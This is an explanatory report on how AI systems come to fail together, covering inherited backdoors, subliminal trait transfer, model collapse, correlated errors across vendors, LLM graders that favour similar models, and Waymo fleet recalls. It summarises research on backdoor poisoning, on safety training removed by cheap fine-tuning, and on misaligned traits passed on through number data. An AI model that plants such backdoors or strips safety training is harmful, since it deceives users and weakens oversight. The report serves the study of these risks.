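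A behaviour more complicated than writing gibberish may need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, though nothing in the results suggests that size alone would protect them.

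### Pretrained encoders and fine-tuning

A product can inherit a defect from one part of another model. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, which turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder to read prompts, and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, used CLIP's picture encoder to process images. An image generator and a chatbot can therefore both depend on CLIP without sharing any weights.

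OpenAI trained both encoders on the same pairs of pictures and captions, so they can have related gaps. It aimed for up to 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 words and phrases, but many had far fewer. According to Chen and colleagues, chatbots built on CLIP also have trouble recognising things that are rare in this kind of data, and image generators built on it have trouble drawing them. The encoders may not be the only cause, because Stable Diffusion also learned from LAION pictures, where the same things are probably rare.

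The danger is clearest when the developer leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. If the encoder turns two different pictures into exactly the same numbers, no later part of the system can tell them apart. In 2024 Tong and colleagues looked for pairs that CLIP represented almost identically despite a visible difference, such as the direction a dog was facing, and asked vision-language models about the difference. LLaVA did about as well as guessing. GPT-4 with vision also did far worse than people, but OpenAI hasn't said which encoder it uses, so we can't confidently attribute its errors to CLIP.

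Sharing a whole foundation model doesn't always make products fail more alike. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP to several image tasks and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to several language tasks. They compared fine-tuning with probing, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small final layer. Probed models therefore share the most weights, and with RoBERTa they had the most similar failures. With CLIP, however, models trained from scratch, without CLIP's weights, failed most alike.

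Perhaps the models trained from scratch had seen few pictures and all failed on the same unusual ones, while CLIP's broad pretraining helped with some of those. A shared model can remove joint errors as well as add them. The result is evidence against the claim that more sharing always means more joint failure, but it concerns errors on ordinary test data and doesn't show what happens when the shared model has a specific serious defect, such as a backdoor.

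Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove such a defect. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that a fine-tuned model has about a 50% chance of inheriting a pretrained model's backdoors and weaknesses to adversarial examples. They also warn that fine-tuning may hide the effects of bad pretraining data on the task a developer tests but leave them in place elsewhere. For instance, wrong labels in the pretraining data consistently made models worse under distribution shift, but hurt ordinary test results only when more than 10% of the data was mislabeled.

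A model can also lose good properties during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues, who weakened a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, for less than $0.20. A company that builds on a tested model can't assume that its own version would still pass the tests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model's answers, so it also picks up the teacher's ordinary mistakes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a less obvious effect, in which the student picks up a trait of the teacher from data unrelated to that trait. They published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

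In the main experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls had no such effect.

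More worrying traits passed on too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which tends to make a model give hostile or dangerous answers on other subjects. A student model trained on numbers generated by this model gave such answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, against less than 1% for the comparison models. This happened even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

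The effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher had different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly had the same starting weights, were an exception.

A model with only two weights shows why the starting weights matter. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The teacher starts with weights of 1 and 1. Further training raises the first weight to 1.2, so its output for the input (1, 0) rises from 1 to 1.2. This rise is the trait. The students never see that input. They only learn to match the teacher's output for (1, 2), which is 1.2 + 2 × 1 = 3.2. After one step of gradient descent with the squared error and a step size of 0.1:

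- A student that started with the teacher's original weights, 1 and 1, has weights of 1.04 and 1.08. Its output for (1, 0) has risen from 1 to 1.04.
- A student that started with weights of 0.5 and 2 has weights of 0.24 and 1.48. Its output for (1, 0) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.24.

Both students now match the teacher exactly on the input they trained on, but only the first has acquired some of the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for neural networks. If the teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step by the student to imitate the teacher can't move the student's weights in the direction opposite to the teacher's step, whatever data the student trains on. Real training takes many steps, so the proof helps explain the effect but doesn't guarantee it.

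The two students have the same architecture, training method and training data, so if any of these were enough to pass on the trait, both would have it. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that sharing weights creates a risk that sharing a method doesn't.

In a later study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in about 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model.

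Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect in a small model when they fine-tuned all its weights, and a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights. The table gives their results for lists of numbers. Pythia and OLMo are families of open language models. A control is a comparison student whose teacher had no special preference.

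| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

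Even the lowest shares are well above what chance would produce, so shared starting weights make the effect much stronger but aren't necessary. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, Qwen chose cats 2.0% of the time before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2% afterwards. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tested only three animals, whereas Tang and colleagues tried thousands of combinations of settings and so had a better chance of finding a rare or weak effect.

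The result changes more when the student learns from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, as it often does in distillation. In this case, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is easier to explain, because the probabilities cover words like "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, the effect became much weaker. Checking the training text for signs of a trait is not enough if the student also receives the probabilities.

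All these student models learned from their teacher's output. None of the studies suggests that a trait can pass between two models merely because both are neural networks.

### Models that learn from generated data

Much of the text and many of the pictures on the web now come from AI systems, and developers also generate training data on purpose. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before, first lost rare cases and eventually produced nonsense, an effect known as *model collapse*.

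Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose a word appears in 2 of 1,000 sentences. If a model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new sentences, there is a 13.5% chance that none of them contains the word. The next model, trained on those sentences, then can't learn the word, and neither can any later one. Even if the word survives, it may have become rarer. After ten generations, there is about a 71% chance that the word has disappeared.

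Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared two cases for a simple statistical model whose first version has an error of E. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the error after n generations is n × E, or 10E after ten. If the generated data is added to the real data and all earlier generated data, the error never rises above about 1.64E. In the team's experiments, small language models and image models followed a similar pattern.

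Keeping real data prevents a runaway decline, but it may not prevent all damage. Dohmatob and colleagues proved in 2025, again for simplified models, that even a small fixed share of generated data can cap how much a model gains from a larger dataset. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

Model collapse is a gradual loss of quality, so it is unlikely to make many systems fail on the same day. But if several companies train on web text from the same popular chatbot, their models may all learn its mistakes and lack the same rare words or facts, even though the companies shared no weights.

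### From a language model to a car

Driving models now have several of these connections to chatbots. Waymo's driving vision-language model may well have started from Gemini's weights, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo from a general vision-language model's weights, so both visible mistakes and hidden traits could in principle pass to them. GPT-5 also wrote explanations used to train Alpamayo. These are more likely to pass on visible mistakes than hidden traits, because GPT-5 presumably started from different weights than Alpamayo.

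Waymo says Gemini's knowledge of the world helps in rare situations, but its account of the system includes no test of whether Gemini's faults also carry over. To test this, engineers could take a known fault in the base model, such as misreading a certain type of temporary sign, and check whether the driving model shares it. They would then fine-tune a different base model on the same driving data. If only the first driving model misread the sign, the fault probably came from its base model. Outsiders could try this with Alpamayo, because its weights are public, but they would need the company's help to test Waymo's model.

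Defects passed between systems within one company may matter as much as those inherited from a chatbot. Waymo's Driver and Simulator share a foundation model with its Critic, which searches recordings for bad driving. If the foundation model is poor at recognising a certain kind of barrier, the Driver may pass too close to it and the Critic may not flag the error. The Simulator might also leave such barriers out of its tests or draw them badly. A collision or a passenger's complaint would still reveal the fault, but only after the car had made the mistake on a real road.

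Waymo also trains the Driver on its own driving, which now covers far more distance than people drove to collect data for it. This resembles the loop behind model collapse, except that only the car's actions come from a model. The streets, the weather and the other road users are real, so new recordings keep adding rare events that the model would never have generated by itself. Whether the Driver learns correctly from these events depends partly on the Critic, which selects which moments to focus on.

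## Do separately built models make the same mistakes?

A company that doesn't fully trust one AI model can buy a second one from another supplier and compare the answers. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both models make. Researchers have tested models from different companies on text, images and speech, and found that the models get the same cases wrong much more often than they would if their errors were independent. The researchers disagree about the cause, because some cases are so hard that almost any system would get them wrong.

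### Rival services that fail on the same cases

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) covers AI services that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sold between 2020 and 2022. Each service judged whether a text was positive or negative, recognised the emotion in a face, or recognised a spoken command. Each task had three rival services and three or four sets of test cases. The total was 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023).

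They define a *systemic failure* as a case that all three services get wrong. The table shows four of the 11 test sets. The third column is the product of the three error rates, which is what the systemic failure rate would be if the errors were independent.

| Test set | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
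| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Chinese takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The observed rate at which all three services were wrong together was higher in all 11 sets. In many of them, when the best service gave a wrong answer, both its rivals were also wrong about half the time.

Improved models corrected few of the mistakes that both rivals also made. When a service improved from one year to the next, these shared mistakes made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's service corrected 303 mistakes on the takeaway reviews between 2020 and 2021, and in each case at least one rival had already been right.

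The companies hadn't disclosed what data or models they used, so nobody can tell from these results whether the services shared data, weights or only a method. People can also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues also compared three image models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were even more uniform than the models'. But the models, unlike the dermatologists, were more likely to all be right or all be wrong on darker skin than on lighter skin, perhaps because their training pictures had the same gap.

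### Wrong answers that language models share

Multiple-choice tests give more detail, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

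- HELM: 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, because each question has three wrong answers
- Hugging Face: 42%, against about 13% by chance, because most questions have nine wrong answers

For some of the pairs that agreed most, the reason was obvious. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. One of them is a vision-language model built from a text model related to the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Agreement that close suggests that they share weights, but doesn't prove it.

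Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different features of a pair of models added to the pair's agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if they came from different companies.

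Better models share more of their mistakes, perhaps because a good model gets the easy questions right, so most of its remaining errors are on questions that are hard or faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some support to this explanation. It describes 160 questions that all 37 language models in a test got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied from about 23% to 100%. On one question all 37 models chose the same answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. If the official answer is wrong, very good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

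In another experiment, 20 language models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate up to 20 firms, each of which chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. With language models, around 20% got none. All the firms were hiring for the same job, though, so some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, and 20 competent human recruiters would also have agreed to reject some of them.

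### One way to measure similarity

Accurate models agree with each other most of the time simply because both are right. A useful measure has to subtract this agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, while a simpler version uses only the option each model chooses.

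Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and each model gets 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. They choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 12.

- Observed agreement: (72 + 9) / 100 = 0.81
- Expected agreement: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653
- Similarity: (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45

The 1/3 is the chance that two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. By the measure Kim and colleagues used, the same pair would score 9/12, or 75%, against a chance level of 33%. An older measure, *error consistency*, counts all wrong answers as the same and gives 0.5. All three measures are valid, so a reader who compares figures from different studies has to check which measure each study used.

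Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of questions, and the trend was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis also suggested that switching from the transformer to Mamba, a different architecture, might not make models much more diverse. If so, the transformer isn't the main cause of the overlap, though Mamba models are also deep networks trained on much the same text.

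### Hard questions and shared faults

Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions could explain the trend, and concluded that they weren't a major cause because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. In 2026, Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty separately and got a quite different result.

They used *item response theory*, which test designers developed for comparing people's exam results. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as:

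probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

θ (theta) is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how much ability matters for that question. Φ turns the total into a probability. It gives 50% for a total of 0 and 97.7% for a total of 2. Once these numbers are fixed, one model's success on a question has no effect on another's.

Suppose two models both have a θ of 1, a is always 1, and half the questions are easy and half are hard.

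- Easy question, with d = 1: Φ(1 + 1) = 97.7%
- Hard question, with d = −1: Φ(1 − 1) = 50%
- Average error rate of each model: (2.3% + 50%) / 2 = 26.1%
- Both wrong, if we consider only the average: 0.261² = 6.8%
- Both wrong in fact: (0.023² + 0.5²) / 2 = 12.5%

The two models are unconnected, but they fail together nearly twice as often as would be expected from their average accuracy. Their error consistency is 0.29, which would look like evidence of a shared fault.

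When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in this way, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Some excess correlation remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The models there fell into two clusters, which corresponded better to developer and model family than to subjects such as maths or reading, so they concluded that some real monoculture exists there.

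The correction can also go too far. If every model in a comparison learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, they will all fail on cows on a beach, and the analysis will classify beach pictures as hard. To measure this effect, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests' errors seemed almost unrelated when the researchers analysed only those models. The correlation appeared only when they added other types of model, which got some of the forests' "hard" cases right. The same thing happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and gradually added others.

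This leaves two explanations for the HELM result. The models' errors may be independent once we allow for how hard each question is, or the models may all be so similar that comparing them can't separate questions that are hard in general from those that are hard only for models of their kind. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which is right.

They also proved that for any pattern of joint failure, some combination of question difficulty, subject and hidden traits makes the models look independent. But if the baseline uses only average accuracy, every hard question counts as evidence of monoculture. Toups and colleagues had defended that baseline as neutral, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They are right about difficulty, but leaving it out is also a choice, and it makes the correlation look larger.

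The best baseline depends on what someone wants to know. A hospital that uses one model to check another needs the raw rate at which both fail, since a patient is no better off if both models missed a tumour because it was hard to see. A regulator deciding whether to require different models needs to know how much of that rate would remain if the models had less in common, which depends heavily on how difficult the cases are.

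### Forecasts and the people who read them

The baseline matters even more for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If we take that figure at face value, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

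Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from research published in 2014, so it can't involve the same questions. The contrast probably exaggerates the problem. The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error therefore includes the same outcome, and a surprising election result makes everybody wrong in the same direction. Suppose half the questions end in yes, and two forecasters who know nothing independently guess around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is 0.25 for the outcome and 0.04 for each forecaster's guesses, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

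Other results in the study are more convincing evidence of shared faults. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models' average squared errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community, which means that much of what the models got wrong was predictable.

Spiro also examined whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, the remaining effect was small and could easily have been chance. The study had only a 23% probability of detecting an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that the errors didn't spread. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled,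 and may rely less on a chatbot than most people do.

The models made mistakes on similar types of question to those people got wrong before ChatGPT existed. This is weak evidence because there were only five categories to compare, but it fits the idea that models learn some of their errors from human writing. If so, chatbots from competing companies could make the same mistake even if all they had in common was the people whose writing they learned from.

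### Similar representations inside the networks

Most of these comparisons involve models that do the same job, but in 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that similarities also arise across different applications. According to their *Platonic representation hypothesis*, networks that learn from text and networks that learn from images develop increasingly similar internal representations as they improve, because text and images describe the same world.

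One test uses pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers find the ten other pictures that an image network represents most similarly, then do the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the share of the ten neighbours that match, so two matches give 0.2. With 1,000 pictures, chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched image networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this means strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

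Kim and colleagues offer later findings of the same kind as a possible explanation for shared errors. For example, researchers can translate one model's embeddings into another's. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. Both explanations are plausible within one field, but they fall well short of showing that a chatbot and a car would fail together. Two networks can both represent a bicycle as more similar to a motorbike than to a tree, and still differ in whether they detect a bicycle in the road.

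The hypothesis also predicts that models will converge towards an accurate picture of the world, which should remove errors. It would explain shared errors mainly where text and pictures are misleading in the same way. For example, cows usually stand on grass, in both photographs and stories, so both kinds of network could learn to associate cows with grass. A company couldn't avoid this shared weakness just by collecting its own data, because the weakness would come from the world and the people who describe it.

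### Votes among separately written programs

Software engineers placed a similar hope in diversity in the 1970s. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two fail together about three times in a million runs. But if a tenth of each version's failures come from a mistake that all three share, the vote fails at least 100 times in a million.

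In 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

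Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

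Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Using coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, they had 23 language models each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests.

In the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The overlap extended across programming languages and tools from different companies. Most of the errors came from a few difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A company can't remove this kind of error by buying another model, because every model is built to the same specification.

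Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a single program. In those groups, at least two of the three programs typically had the same bug, so the wrong answer won the vote. An engineer who picked three programs at random would have had a good chance of getting a group that never failed, but would have needed further tests to know whether they had.

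*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the potential benefit of voting a group of programs achieves. It compares the reliability of groups of three and five programs with the reliability they would have if their failures were independent. Suppose each program passes 90% of tests. With independent failures, a majority vote of three would pass 97.2% and a vote of five 99.1%. If all the programs fail on the same 8% of tests, neither group can pass more than 92%, so adding two programs to a group of three barely helps.

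A majority vote can even increase the chance of error on hard cases. If three independent models each have a 60% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time. This also limits the ensembles that Hedden and Raghavan recommend, at least if those ensembles use a simple majority vote.

Cohen and colleagues consider how to get models that fail separately when there is only one dataset. Retraining on the same data helps only with mistakes due to chance in training. For mistakes that come from an unrepresentative dataset, engineers can train each model on a separate part of the data, but each model then learns from less data and may make more mistakes. Splitting the data can't help with a flaw that affects every part of it, such as a wrong rule that all the labellers followed.

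Some engineers have used two versions more cautiously. Knight and Leveson mention a control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two programs and disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long, and a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. A driverless car could similarly slow down when two perception systems disagree. This makes a disagreement safe but causes unnecessary stops, and it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

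### When a model and its tester have the same blind spots

AI developers often use one model to grade another, and errors that the two models share can inflate the score. Suppose a student model gets 60 of 100 questions right and the grading model would get 80 right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 9 of them. The grader marks those 9 answers as correct. It also marks 5 of the student's correct answers as wrong, because it would get those questions wrong itself. The student therefore scores 64 instead of 60.

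Kim and colleagues found throughout their data that models used as graders inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Graders favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

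Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from N-version programming to the case where AI systems both write software and test it. The formula also works for driving:

rate of undetected faults = average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the tester tends to miss faults in the same conditions where the system tends to make them. Suppose a driving system operates equally often in heavy rain and clear weather, and engineers can choose between two testers that each miss 30% of faults on average.

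| | Heavy rain | Clear weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system makes a fault | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Tester A misses a fault | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Tester B misses a fault | 10% | 50% | 30% |

If the tester and the driving system made mistakes independently, 1.65% of situations would contain an undetected fault. With tester A, the figure is 2.55%, because both it and the driving system are weak in rain. With tester B, it is 0.75%. A good tester for a particular system therefore has different weaknesses from that system, even if its average score is no better.

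Engineers can measure this by planting faults that the system didn't produce itself, then comparing the tester's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the system's own faults. In this example, tester A would miss 30% of planted faults spread evenly over both kinds of weather, but 46% of the driving system's own. Ghanem calls the second rate divided by the first the *coincident-failure ratio*, which is about 1.5 here. He argues that hiring a different team or supplier no longer guarantees independence if both use related models. He acknowledges that his wider claim, that AI systems which build, defend and attack software will fail together, is still a hypothesis.

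At Waymo, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from one foundation model. Waymo trains the Driver in the Simulator with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. When the Critic finds poor driving in a road recording, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains the Driver on it. Waymo then tests the new Driver in the Simulator and uses the Critic to check whether the problem is gone.

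A fault in the shared model, such as poor recognition of a certain kind of barrier, can pass through all of these steps. Training could even make the fault worse, because a Driver trained on mistaken scores gets better at whatever they reward. The Critic is much more likely to detect an error of judgement, such as pulling out too close to a cyclist whom the model has correctly located. Waymo adapts the Critic to a different task from the Driver. A system that works from recordings can also use later footage, so it could recognise a cyclist 50 metres away who was clearly visible two seconds later.

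Crashes on real roads provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's assessment. Waymo says its cars have reduced serious-injury crashes more than tenfold compared with human drivers. If correct, this limits how common dangerous undetected faults can be, but it doesn't rule out rare ones. A fault that causes one crash every 100 million miles on average has about a 14% chance of causing none in 200 million. The software also changes over time, so some of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

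The validation layer in the car adds less protection if it depends on the same perception as the Driver. Waymo says the foundation model's list of objects and map of the road make it possible to validate the driving as it happens, which suggests that the layer depends at least partly on that perception.

Waymo could publish a coincident-failure ratio for its Critic and its validation layer without revealing how either works. For example, it could report how often they miss faults that engineers planted by hand and how often they miss the Driver's own faults. Somebody would have to run both companies' perception systems on the same scenes to find out whether a competitor's system would have caught the same faults. This would be harder than comparing chatbots, because a car with only cameras can't use Waymo's lidar recordings, and a fair test might need both cars on the same road at the same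 time.

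## What has happened when many systems failed at once

Competing perception systems are hard to compare, but public records show what happens when many copies of one system fail together. The records are most complete for driverless taxis, because a stalled car blocks a street in plain view and US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects.

### Stalled cars in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask the company to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's explanation, quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the cars passed through more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some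 answers came late. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the wider gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals.

A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number received to 30, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait half an hour for an answer.

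More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars may have been much lower. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

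Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company announced a software update for the whole fleet three days after the power cut. According to Smart Cities Dive, the update should let the cars cross unlit junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and training for first responders.

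The cars had the same software and the same trigger, but the bottleneck was the service that answered their requests for confirmation. The failure was therefore mainly one of shared infrastructure, although a driving system that needed less confirmation would have strained that service less. Stanford CIS also notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other. Staff may have to move them in a particular order, and a company that treats each car as independent may not be prepared for that.

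On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. The police blamed a "system malfunction", which could mean a fault in a server or in the cars' software. A central fault or a lost connection seems more likely than 100 separate mistakes in perception, but the police's description is too vague to confirm this.

### Three attempts to keep cars out of road works

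Waymo's trouble with freeway closures came from the way its cars drive. The company started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 and described the first failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned road works in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

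On 18 May, seven self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. These were seven of the 13 such events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. If the 13 had been scattered at random over that period, the chance of seven or more on one day would have been about one in 2 million. Road works stay in place for hours, so cars running the same software can reach them one after another and make the same mistake.

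Waymo stopped using freeways again and in June recalled 3,871 cars, all those that could drive on a freeway without a human driver. According to its filing, the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the road works, or both. The first is a fault in deciding what to do, and the second is a fault in perception. Waymo doesn't specify which parts of the software were learned, but in its published design neural networks largely handle both tasks.

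Waymo describes the repair in an amended filing published by NHTSA. The new software recognises road works better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may have entered them. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more. It updated the cars between 16 and 29 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The June repair did not solve the problem. Waymo's next recall covers eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three apparently involved the cars that entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that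 the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

The repair may still have reduced the number of failures per mile. The filings list 13 events in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, but Waymo had more cars in autumn and offered freeway rides in more cities. It had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Nobody can calculate the rates without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

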